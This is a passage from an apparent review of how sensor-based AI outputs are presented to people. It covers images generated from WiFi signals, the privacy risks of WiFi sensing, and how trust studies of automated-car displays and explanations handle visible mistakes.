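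The researchers blame the variety and complexity of house chores. Another likely reason is that the figure has no iron, vacuum cleaner or laundry. Activities can be hard to recognise without their objects, since ironing without an iron is just an arm moving back and forth. The groups were also confusing because a seated figure could fit either "static", which included sitting, or a separate "sitting" group, which included watching TV and driving.

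This test had right answers, which makes it more informative than the ratings of GeXSe and VCHAR. But people only had to recognise what the figure was doing, not explain why the model had chosen a label or decide whether that label was correct.

### From a WiFi signal to an image

A WiFi device sends data on many narrow frequency bands, called subcarriers. Walls, furniture and people reflect the signal, and the reflections strengthen some subcarriers and weaken others. The receiver measures these changes to correct for them, and these measurements are called channel state information (CSI). Each subcarrier's measurement is a complex number, but Ramesh and Nishio use only its amplitude, √(Re² + Im²). For example, a measurement of 3 + 4i has an amplitude of 5. When someone crosses the room, the pattern of amplitudes changes.

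Like VCHAR, their system, LatentCSI, builds on Stable Diffusion, in this case version 1.5. Ramesh and Nishio kept its diffusion model and decoder and replaced only the encoder, which compresses a photograph into a latent code. Their new network, f_w, takes the WiFi amplitudes x and predicts the code that the original encoder would have produced from a photograph y taken at the same moment. Training adjusts the network's weights w to minimise the average squared error:

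‖f_w(x) − μ(y)‖²

Here μ(y) is the photograph's actual code, a grid of 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers. The finished image has 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 values. In the researchers' own recordings, the WiFi input had 1,992 amplitudes, so the image contains nearly 400 colour values for every measured amplitude.

The system can decode the predicted code directly, or it can first add noise and have the diffusion model remove it, guided by a text prompt. A setting called strength determines how much noise the system adds. At zero, the image depends only on the predicted code. At higher strengths, the noise hides more of the code, and the diffusion model replaces more of the image with content that fits the prompt. The published examples of prompting use a strength of 0.6 and 100 denoising steps.

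Ramesh and Nishio suggest using prompts to change a person's face or clothing. The operator's words then determine these details, so a burglar in the living room could appear as an elderly man in a cardigan if the prompt describes one.

### The room comes from earlier photographs

For the first data set, one person walked back and forth in a small room for 25 minutes while a camera and two small computers with WiFi cards recorded 15,000 pairs of photographs and signals. The second was part of a public data set, MM-Fi, in which two people raised or waved an arm while standing in place. For both, the researchers used most of the pairs for training and held some back for testing.

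The colour of the floor in the generated image comes from the training photographs, because WiFi amplitudes do not record colour. Colours, furniture and camera angle hardly change, so the network can learn them once and use the signal mainly to work out where the person is and how they are standing. If someone later moved the sofa, the image might still show it in its old place. If the training photographs showed only the father, a visitor might appear with the father's build and clothes.

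Strohmayer, Sterzinger and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this limitation in *Through-Wall Imaging based on WiFi Channel State Information*. They trained a similar system on ten minutes of walking in an office and warn that it may not work for new people or rooms without further adaptation.

The table shows where the visible details come from in the two main systems.

| Detail | SEZ-HARN's stick figure | LatentCSI's image |
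|---|---|---|
| Type of activity | Motion sensors, through the model | Viewers infer it from the posture |
| Position in the room | Not shown | WiFi signal |
| Posture and movement | Videos of other people | WiFi signal, based on poses in the training photographs |
| Face and clothing | Not shown | Training photographs, prompt and diffusion model |
| Furniture and colours | Not shown | Training photographs, prompt and diffusion model |

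The position of furniture could also be measured. MIT News' *Generative AI improves a wireless vision system that sees through obstructions* describes research that uses reflected wireless signals to capture indoor scenes and hidden objects. But a generative model completes the shapes of the hidden objects, so their outlines would still be partly a guess.

### Convincing images in the wrong place

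Ramesh and Nishio compared LatentCSI with a similar network that predicts pixels directly. Lower values are better for pixel error and for Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the measure of realism that Sun and colleagues used for GeXSe. Structural similarity is 1 when two images are identical.

| Data set and network | FID | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking person, LatentCSI | 134.2 | 18.95 | 0.87 |
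| Walking person, direct pixels | 268.0 | 20.45 | 0.84 |
| Arm movements, LatentCSI | 28.2 | 7.87 | 0.94 |
| Arm movements, direct pixels | 47.7 | 7.15 | 0.97 |

LatentCSI also trained three to six times faster. On the arm movements, its images looked more like real photographs than those of the other network, but matched the actual photographs less closely. Results were similar when the researchers scored only the part of each image that contained a person. None of the scores measures how far the person in the image was from their true position, or whether the correct arm was raised.

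The scores also come from images made at a strength of zero, without the diffusion step or a prompt. This made sense for testing the new encoder, but it means nobody scored the images with the most invented detail.

Earlier systems used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. *RFGAN* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used this method to make images of people from radio reflections. *CSI2Image* (Kato, Iwasaki and colleagues, 2020) generated images of 64 × 64 pixels from WiFi signals, and its results show that more realistic images are not always more accurate.

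In their simplest test, Kato and colleagues had a person stand in one of three places. They trained one generator to match the photographs, another only to fool the second network, and a third to do both. They then ran an object detector on the images to find the person. Its average confidence was highest, at 94.5%, for images from the generator trained only to fool the second network, compared with about 91% for the other two. But that generator put the person in the right place only 21.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the others did so about 90% of the time.

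The generators' errors also looked different. When the two more accurate generators were wrong, their images contained pale shadows in more than one place. The third produced a clean image of a person in the wrong place. A viewer might have recognised the shadows as a sign of uncertainty, but the clean image contained no such sign.

LatentCSI's encoder could produce a similar blur when the signal fits two positions, because its training, like GeXSe's, favours averages. The diffusion step would then tend to turn the blur into a sharp image of a person. The blurry image at zero diffusion strength may be more useful than the finished one to someone who wants to know how reliable a detection is.

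### Whether a plain figure misleads less

One clear advantage of a stick figure is that viewers won't think the sensors detected a blue jumper or recognised a face. With a photograph, viewers have to know which details to ignore, and most people have learned to treat photographs as records of what was in front of a camera.

But because a stick figure shows so little, people may trust what it does show. It looks like motion capture, so viewers may assume it shows the measured angle of every joint. In SEZ-HARN's case, they would be wrong. A physiotherapist who sees a steadily walking figure might conclude that a patient's limp has gone, when the steady walk came from an online video. LatentCSI's image would show the patient's face and clothes less reliably than a camera, but the posture in it would at least depend on the patient's own movements.

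Even figures based on the person's own movements contain some guesswork. *Through-Wall Human Mesh Recovery Using Radio Signals* (Zhao et al., 2019) calls reconstructing a body's surface from radio signals a "highly under-constrained problem", meaning that many bodies could fit the same signal. The paper's network narrows the choice partly by learning how people usually move. This probably improves most figures, but it could make an unusual movement, such as a tremor or a stumble, look more normal than it was.

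Which picture is safer depends on what the viewer wants to know. Suppose a daughter wants to see whether her father is in his chair or on the floor. SEZ-HARN's figure does not show where he is, while LatentCSI's image does, if the network was trained on examples of both positions. The person in Ramesh and Nishio's own recordings only walked back and forth, so a network trained on such recordings might draw a fallen man standing up.

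The best choice for her is probably a plain figure that shows her father's measured posture and position. It could fade or split into several faint figures when the signal is ambiguous, to show the system's uncertainty. This would keep the useful information from the WiFi image without the invented face.

There is no direct evidence on how people would respond. Ramesh and Nishio did not ask anyone to judge their images, and neither study tested whether laypeople can understand why the model gave its output or spot its mistakes. The object detector in Kato and colleagues' experiment was most confident about the least accurate images, but people may react differently. A test like the one outlined for VCHAR could compare how people respond to the same detections shown as stick figures and as photographs.

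### Privacy when a sensor without a camera produces a photograph

Many people who would accept a WiFi receiver in the bedroom would refuse a camera. *WiFi-Based Person-Centric Sensing* (Strohmayer, 2025) presents WiFi as an alternative that protects visual privacy, but lists the "abstract, non-intuitive nature of WiFi signals" among the obstacles to its use. Generating an image from the signal makes it easier to interpret, but also gives the resident's relatives something very like the camera footage the resident wanted to avoid.

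Strohmayer and colleagues argue that their images still protect privacy because the system invents people's identities based on its training data. In a home with one resident, however, viewers already know who the person is, and the image can reveal that she is in bed at noon or has a visitor. An invented identity can also harm a neighbour who was never there, if the person in the image resembles them.

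Ramesh and Nishio instead worry that networks trained directly on photographs reproduce details such as faces, and they expect the small latent code to lose most of them. This is plausible, but they did not test whether anyone could recognise the person in the generated images. Their method also needs a camera during training, so a resident who objects to cameras would have to accept one temporarily.

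In the news article *AI Turns Wi-Fi Signals Into High-Resolution Images With Stable Diffusion 3*, Harper considers LatentCSI no greater threat to privacy than existing WiFi motion sensing. But Harper expects that similar systems could extend surveillance to places that cameras don't cover, mostly in private businesses and government buildings.

People can be identified from the WiFi signal even if nobody turns it into an image. *Hybrid-DP Diffusion for Privacy-Preserving Wi-Fi CSI Sensing and Biometric Template Generation* cites recent studies in which channel state information revealed people's identity and physical characteristics. In *XModal-ID*, Korany, Karanam and colleagues (2019) compared WiFi signals from a person walking behind a wall with video footage of a person walking, and used gait to determine whether the two were the same person. Blurring the face in a generated image would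 not prevent identification if the provider keeps the raw signal.

A stick figure that closely follows someone's movements might reveal their identity through their walk. SEZ-HARN's figures carry little of this risk because they mostly show how other people move. A doctor monitoring a patient's walking would need a figure that reproduces the patient's own gait, which might also identify the patient.

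## What an automated car shows its passengers

Passengers in an automated car can compare its display with the street outside, whereas relatives who see a stick figure or a generated photograph of a distant room usually can't check it against the room. This makes cars a good setting for studying how people respond when an explanation reveals that the system has made a mistake, a question that most studies of home and body sensors leave out.

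### From sensors to a planned path

An automated car has cameras, radar and laser scanners. Radar measures the distance and speed of objects with radio waves, and laser scanners measure distance with pulses of light. Software combines the sensor readings with maps and satellite positioning. It then detects the objects around the car, such as a cyclist or a road sign, predicts what other road users will do next, and uses both results to plan the car's path. *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust* (Colley, Rädler and colleagues, 2022) classifies in-car displays by these three stages.

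| What passengers see | Stage | How they can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured objects, or boxes around them | Detection | Compare them with the street |
| Symbols above pedestrians' heads | Prediction | Wait to see who crosses |
| Arrows in front of other vehicles | Prediction | Wait to see where they go |
| Arrows in front of their own car | Planning | Wait to see where it goes |

Errors can carry over from one stage to the next. If the car does not detect a cyclist, it cannot predict the cyclist's path and may plan its own path straight through them.

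A display needs semantic segmentation to colour objects. A neural network gives every pixel of a camera image a score for each class, such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian", and assigns the pixel to the class with the highest score. Brandt et al. (2025) suggest in *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles to Support Remote Assistant's Understanding* that colouring objects may be more transparent than drawing boxes around them, because it is closer to how the network works. Their displays are for staff who assist automated cars remotely, not for passengers.

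Coloured objects show what the network detected. They can look like a heat map, but they don't show what influenced the car's next move. A parked van, for example, has the same colour whether or not the car is braking for it.

Intersection over union, a common measure of segmentation quality, divides the number of pixels in both the coloured area and the real object by the number in either. Suppose a pedestrian covers 1,000 pixels and the network colours 1,000 pixels, 900 of them on the pedestrian. Together the two areas cover 1,100 pixels, so the score is 900/1,100 = 0.82. The network in the first real-street experiment below averaged just over 0.80 across all classes on a standard set of street images. This average does not show how many pedestrians the network missed completely, which is probably what passengers would most want to know.

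The colours also hide close decisions. A pixel that scores 0.51 for "pedestrian" and 0.49 for "road sign" gets the same solid colour as one that scores 0.99 for "pedestrian". Passengers can see the uncertainty only if the highest-scoring class changes between frames and makes the colour flicker, so an error that repeats in every frame gives them no visible sign.

### Coloured objects on the windscreen

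*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments on visualizations with coloured objects. The experiments measured trust, mental load and situation awareness (knowing what is nearby, what it means and what will happen next).

In the first experiment, 32 people watched five 50-second videos of a simulated drive. One video had no colours. The other four coloured either moving objects alone or moving objects and road signs, and showed the colours on a dashboard tablet or on the view through the windscreen. The simulation contained the exact position of every object, so the colouring had no errors. People preferred the windscreen versions and reported less mental load with them than with the tablet. Compared with no display, colouring all the objects on the windscreen raised self-rated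 situation awareness from 16.25 to 19.56. Trust rose from 4.29 to 5.17, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.051).

In the second experiment, 41 people watched a real drive through the centre of Ulm, in Germany, once with colours and once without. This time a neural network coloured the objects and made some mistakes, and the researchers left in the flicker to convey its uncertainty. Self-rated situation awareness rose from 16.61 without colours to 21.02 with them. Trust was almost identical (3.31 and 3.32), and mental load did not change significantly.

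The situation awareness scores come from a questionnaire called SART. People rate how much attention the situation demanded (D), how much attention they supplied (S) and how well they understood it (U). The score is

situation awareness = U + S − D.

In the simulation, the windscreen versions averaged 14.41 for understanding, 17.27 for attention supplied and 12.64 for attention demanded, giving an awareness score of 14.41 + 17.27 − 12.64 = 19.04. The tablet versions scored 12.56 + 18.28 − 13.69 = 17.15, so people reported paying more attention with the tablet but understanding less. Because the formula counts attention as awareness, a display can raise the score just by making people more alert. On the real footage, ratings of both attention and understanding went up.

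To test whether people knew what was around the car, researchers could pause the video, hide the picture and ask whether there was a cyclist on the right. The first experiment included one factual question, about how far away the car detected objects. The correct answer was 35 metres, and people estimated about 30 metres for moving objects and 35 for fixed ones. The estimates did not differ significantly between displays, or with and without a display.

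People who watched the real drive rated the car's ability to recognise objects more highly with the colours than without them, despite the visible mistakes. One participant, who had trusted the system more without the display, drew the opposite conclusion: "The visualization made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". The unchanged average for trust could mean that the colours had little effect on anyone, or that some people gained trust while others lost it.

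Colley and colleagues also looked at 50 papers that contained coloured street scenes and found no common colour scheme. If carmakers do not agree on one, passengers may have to learn a new scheme whenever they change cars.

### Detection, prediction and planning compared

In the 2022 experiment, 216 people watched a similar drive through Ulm online. Each saw one of eight displays, which covered every combination of showing or hiding the three stages. Pedestrians and cyclists appeared in red, vehicles in blue and road signs in yellow. Circles above pedestrians showed whether the system's prediction was that they would cross, that they would stay on the pavement, or uncertain. Arrows showed the predicted paths of other vehicles and the car's own planned path, in colours ranging from blue for certain to pink for uncertain.

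Neural networks produced the detections and the predictions about pedestrians. Colley and colleagues found no system that could predict vehicle paths from video alone, so they drew the arrows for these paths by hand, including the one for the car's own path. The table shows the main significant effects, averaged over the other two stages.

| Rating | Stage shown or hidden | Hidden | Shown |
|---|---|---|---|
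| Trust (1–5) | Planning | 3.54 | 3.11 |
| Mental load (1–20) | Prediction | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many visual elements (1–7) | Prediction | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1–7) | Prediction | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Quality of steering (1–7) | Prediction | 5.99 | 5.64 |

In one study, people trusted the car less when they saw its planned path. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes this result as an increase in trust, but the original figures show a decrease. Path displays may work better in other settings. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study in which path displays raised trust.

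People found the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear when they saw the planned path alone than when they didn't see it, but clearer when they saw the path and the coloured objects together. The path alone may have confused them because they could not see what the car was reacting to. An arrow bending left makes more sense if the display also shows that the car has detected a cyclist on the right.

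Displaying the car's predictions lowered even the ratings of its steering, although it steered identically in every video. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a poor impression of one ability affects judgments of others. People who saw the predictions were also more inclined to think they would have driven better themselves.

None of the displays tested in 2022 significantly changed overall situation awareness, whereas coloured objects had clearly raised it in 2021. This may be because everyone in 2021 watched the drive both with and without colours and could compare the two, while each person in 2022 saw only one version. The Blackjack players, whose ratings were about equal for all explanations, also saw only one version each.

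The researchers interpret the lower ratings as a sign that people overtrust automated cars and that the displays gave them a more realistic view. They reason that the participants, who were only moderately interested in such cars, probably did not know how well the technology works. This is plausible for the ratings of pedestrian recognition, because the networks made real mistakes that people could see. It explains the drop in trust less well, because the planned path was a drawing and so could not show the mistakes of a real planning system. The coloured objects did contain real mistakes, but they had no significant overall effect on trust.

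Nobody checked whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The researchers could have counted the pedestrians that the network missed and compared that number with people's estimates. Another difficulty is that the networks did not drive the car. The researchers filmed the drive with a phone and added the networks' output later, so the braking did not depend on whether a network detected a pedestrian.

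### In real cars and over several days

The type of display may matter less than having one at all. *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?* (Colley, Krauß and colleagues, 2021) compared four displays with no display in a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. All four increased trust and perceived safety, but there were hardly any significant differences between them. This effect could come partly from the reassurance of getting any explanation, as with the empty sentences in the pension experiment.

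In 2023, Flohr and colleagues and Kim and colleagues each ran a study in real vehicles on the road. Flohr and colleagues used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a person secretly does the work of the automated system. Colley and colleagues reported in 2026 that both studies confirmed that displays of detected objects and the planned path are important for maintaining appropriate trust, and that these displays can make the ride more useful and pleasant. The two studies complement the online experiments because passengers on a real road feel the car brake and could be hurt if it fails to.

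Jansen and colleagues tested whether people's opinions change with experience. Fifty people watched an eight-minute drive every morning and evening for three days, as if commuting. The display showed coloured objects and predictions about pedestrians from real networks, including the networks' mistakes. Average trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third. Perceived safety rose from 0.94 to 1.60 on a scale from −3 to +3. Situation awareness and mental load did not change.

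By their own ratings, people therefore came to trust the car more but did not become more aware of what was going on around it. All of them had the display, so the increase in trust may have come from six drives on which nothing went wrong rather than from the display. The networks were no more reliable on the third day than on the first. The extra trust may have corrected excessive caution, or people may have learned to ignore mistakes on the display. The study's measures cannot distinguish these two explanations.

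### A display tuned to one passenger

Some passengers want to see everything the car detects, and others find this distracting. OptiCarVis, a method that Jansen, Colley and their colleagues introduced in 2025, adjusts the display to each person. Its 16 settings control which elements appear, such as coloured objects and predicted paths, and how large or transparent they are.

OptiCarVis uses Bayesian optimisation to choose which version of the display to show. The passenger watches a 33-second simulated drive with one version and rates it. The program uses these ratings to build a statistical model that estimates how the passenger would rate versions they have not seen, and how uncertain each estimate is. For the next drive, it picks a version with a high estimated rating or one whose rating would improve the model's estimates a lot, and the process repeats.

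The ratings cover several goals, including trust, perceived safety, mental load and visual appeal, and these goals can conflict. Suppose version A gets 4.2 for trust and 6 for mental load, version B gets 4.5 and 9, and version C gets 4.1 and 8. The program can discard C because A has higher trust and lower mental load. It keeps both A and B because B has higher trust but A has lower mental load. The versions that no other version beats on every goal form the Pareto front. In a first online study with 117 people, the optimised displays improved trust, perceived safety and predictability without increasing mental load.

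The 2026 study by Colley and colleagues followed 74 people over three days. On the first day, people got no display, an average of eight experts' designs, a display they had designed themselves, or one the program had optimised for them. The people with displays were randomly divided into a group that kept the same display for the next two days and a group whose display the program adjusted once a day. Everyone watched a three-minute drive each day and rated it. The table shows the averages for the group whose displays kept changing.

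| Rating | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Mental load (1–20) | 7.3 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Usefulness (1–7) | 5.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |

In the group with fixed displays, perceived safety hardly changed, and ratings of usefulness and appearance fell. A display that people like on the first ride may therefore lose some of its appeal within days unless it keeps adapting.

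The group with changing displays had higher trust overall, but the gap between the groups did not grow significantly over the three days, so it is uncertain whether the daily adjustments caused it. The two groups did differ significantly in how perceived safety, mental load and usefulness changed over that time. The researchers think that part of the benefit came from novelty and repeated exposure, and they make no claims about weeks or months of use.

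A more basic problem is that all of the program's goals are ratings, so it favours displays that increase trust whether or not the car deserves it. If a passenger's trust drops whenever the colours reveal a missed cyclist, the program can improve its results by making the colours nearly transparent or turning them off. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that optimised displays could affect how well people monitor the car, and recommend also measuring actual safety, situation awareness and how well people take over control. Adding a scored question about the street to the program's goals would make it less likely to select a display that hides what passengers need to know.

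### When the car gives a wrong reason

The most direct experiment on visible mistakes used speech instead of pictures. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each person took three rides of about four to six minutes while the car announced what it had detected and why it was stopping, starting or changing lanes.

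On one ride, the explanations were vague. The car called pedestrians "road users", all other moving objects "vehicles" and traffic lights "traffic signs", without mentioning their colour. On the other two rides, the explanations were specific, for example "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". The researchers added mistakes to these explanations, making 1 of 22 wrong on the first of the two rides and 12 of 24 wrong on the second. The car might call a pedestrian a cyclist, or say that a green traffic light was switched off. The mistakes never affected the driving, and the car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on all three rides.

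After each ride, people rated their feelings from 1 to 7. During the rides, they could press a button whenever the car made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe.

| Average | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

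On the ride with many mistakes, people were significantly more anxious and pressed the button significantly more often than on either of the other two. About two thirds of them commented that its explanations were implausible. The researchers also tracked people's eye movements, but these did not correlate with anxiety.

The earlier paper *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2023) covers only the vague ride and the ride with a single mistake. It reports the same number of participants and identical averages, so it evidently describes the same experiment and is not independent confirmation. It found that specific explanations significantly increased people's wish to take over. The analysis of all three rides reports a significant difference in this wish only between the vague ride and the one with many mistakes.

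Omeiza and colleagues call the problem a transparency paradox. Vague explanations hide the car's mistakes and keep passengers calm, whereas specific ones expose the mistakes and can make passengers anxious. The results support this only in part, because one mistake in 22 made almost no difference to how safe or anxious passengers felt. Specific explanations clearly made passengers feel worse only when the explanations were very often wrong. Every ride also included explanations, so the experiment cannot show that either kind made people calmer than no explanation would have.

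Vague explanations can make a car appear more competent without changing its perception. Suppose a car can tell vans from cars 80% of the time and vehicles from pedestrians 99% of the time. "Van ahead" will be wrong far more often than "vehicle ahead". One participant wrote about the ride with vague explanations that "it feels like the vehicle has a better understanding of the surroundings". The vague wording gave this person fewer chances to notice a mistake.

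Pictures can be vague in the same way, and the categories designers choose determine which of the car's mistakes passengers can see. The 2022 display, for example, used red for both pedestrians and cyclists, so passengers would not have seen the car confuse the two.

### What lower trust means

If people trust a car less after seeing its mistakes, the display may have failed or it may have worked as intended. One could call it a failure because the mistakes in the simulator were harmless. The car drove correctly on every ride, so people who became anxious gained nothing from their anxiety. One participant wanted to look at the buildings but felt they had to make sure the car was making the right decision. Real passengers who feel this way might stop using a car that drives more safely than they do.

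However, a car that gets half of its explanations wrong has poor perception, even if nothing goes wrong in five minutes. Omeiza and colleagues note that such mistakes could cause bad decisions in more complicated traffic, because different road users move differently. People who became more cautious after hearing the mistakes reacted sensibly, and the participant who kept watching the road did what a person responsible for supervising the car should do.

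Lower trust can also go together with better behaviour. The 2021 paper by Colley and colleagues cites an experiment in which drivers who saw bars indicating how well the automation could cope trusted it less than drivers without the bars, but took over control sooner. If the experiment had measured only trust, the bars would have seemed unhelpful.

The two interpretations differ mainly on what people should trust. In the simulator, the car's perception was poor but its driving was perfect, so lower trust was calibrated to the perception but not to the driving. A general statement such as "I trust the system" does not distinguish trust in the car's perception from trust in its driving.

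As with the hundred fall alerts, the deciding measure is the difference between how often passengers step in when a mistake matters and how often they do when it doesn't. Researchers could simulate 20 mistakes, ten that would lead to a dangerous manoeuvre and ten that are harmless, and give participants a stop button. The table shows invented results for three displays.

| Display | Stops for dangerous mistakes (of 10) | Stops for harmless mistakes (of 10) | Difference |
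|---|---|---|---|
| Hides mistakes | 2 | 1 | 10 percentage points |
| Makes people nervous about everything | 9 | 8 | 10 percentage points |
| Shows which mistakes matter | 8 | 2 | 60 percentage points |

The second and third displays might lower trust by the same amount, but only the third helps people judge the car. That display would probably have to show both what the car detects and the path it plans to take. A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist is less worrying if the planned path stops well before the crossing than if it continues across.

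In the experiments described here, no mistake shown on the display led to danger, and the car kept driving safely every time someone lost trust in it. The results therefore cannot show whether losing trust would have helped in an emergency.

The simulator's button could provide a partial answer if the software recorded when people pressed it, because the researchers could then compare presses after wrong explanations with presses after correct ones. The published totals show only that people did not react to most of the mistakes. Even if each of the average 4.90 presses on the last ride had been a response to a different mistake, people would have reacted to only 41% of the 12 mistakes. Some presses must have had other causes, because people pressed the button an average of 1.64 times on the ride with a single mistake.

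A stop button is less relevant in cars that give passengers no way to intervene. These passengers mainly decide whether to get in and whether to watch the road. Researchers could give people rides in several simulated cars with different accident rates, without any accidents during the rides, and ask which car they would use again. If a display led more people to choose the safer cars, it would have improved their judgement, regardless of its effect on average trust.

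### What passengers can check

Jansen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Woide and colleagues tested a bird's-eye display of the vehicles a car had detected. The display built trust only when people could check it against what they saw outside, and it undermined their trust when it showed vehicles that did not exist.

Results from cars may not apply to sensors in homes, mainly because a passenger can easily notice a specific mistake. A passenger who hears "cyclist" and sees a pedestrian knows that the car is wrong. A daughter who reads that her father handled a pill has nothing to compare this with, and the detail may make a wrong detection more convincing, as with other fluent explanations. More specific explanations can therefore reduce over-reliance in a car but increase it in a home.

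Whether people can check a body sensor's label depends on who they are and what the sensor measures. Someone carrying a phone can check a label such as "walking" from memory, but their doctor can't, and few people wearing a heart monitor can check its label.

Passengers cannot check everything the display shows. Comparing it with the street is harder at night or in fog, and many people will want to read or sleep during the ride. Some displays also show things passengers cannot see. The one in the 2026 study could show cars hidden behind buildings, and passengers would have to trust that those cars were there until they came into view.

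Checking also works only if passengers know what the display is supposed to include. Colley and colleagues highlighted all the traffic objects that matter for driving because they assumed passengers would otherwise think the car had missed the rest. Showing only the nearest pedestrian would reduce clutter, but it might alarm a passenger who sees three more on the pavement. A short note such as "showing only people near our path" would prevent this misunderstanding.

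Passengers can check a car's display by looking out of the window. Relatives using a home system cannot do this, but designers could give them a partial substitute. If the resident occasionally confirmed or corrected a detection, the display could show the results next to each new one, for example "right in 14 of the last 20 checks for taking medicines". Relatives would still not know whether today's detection is correct, but they could judge how much to rely on it before deciding whether to call.
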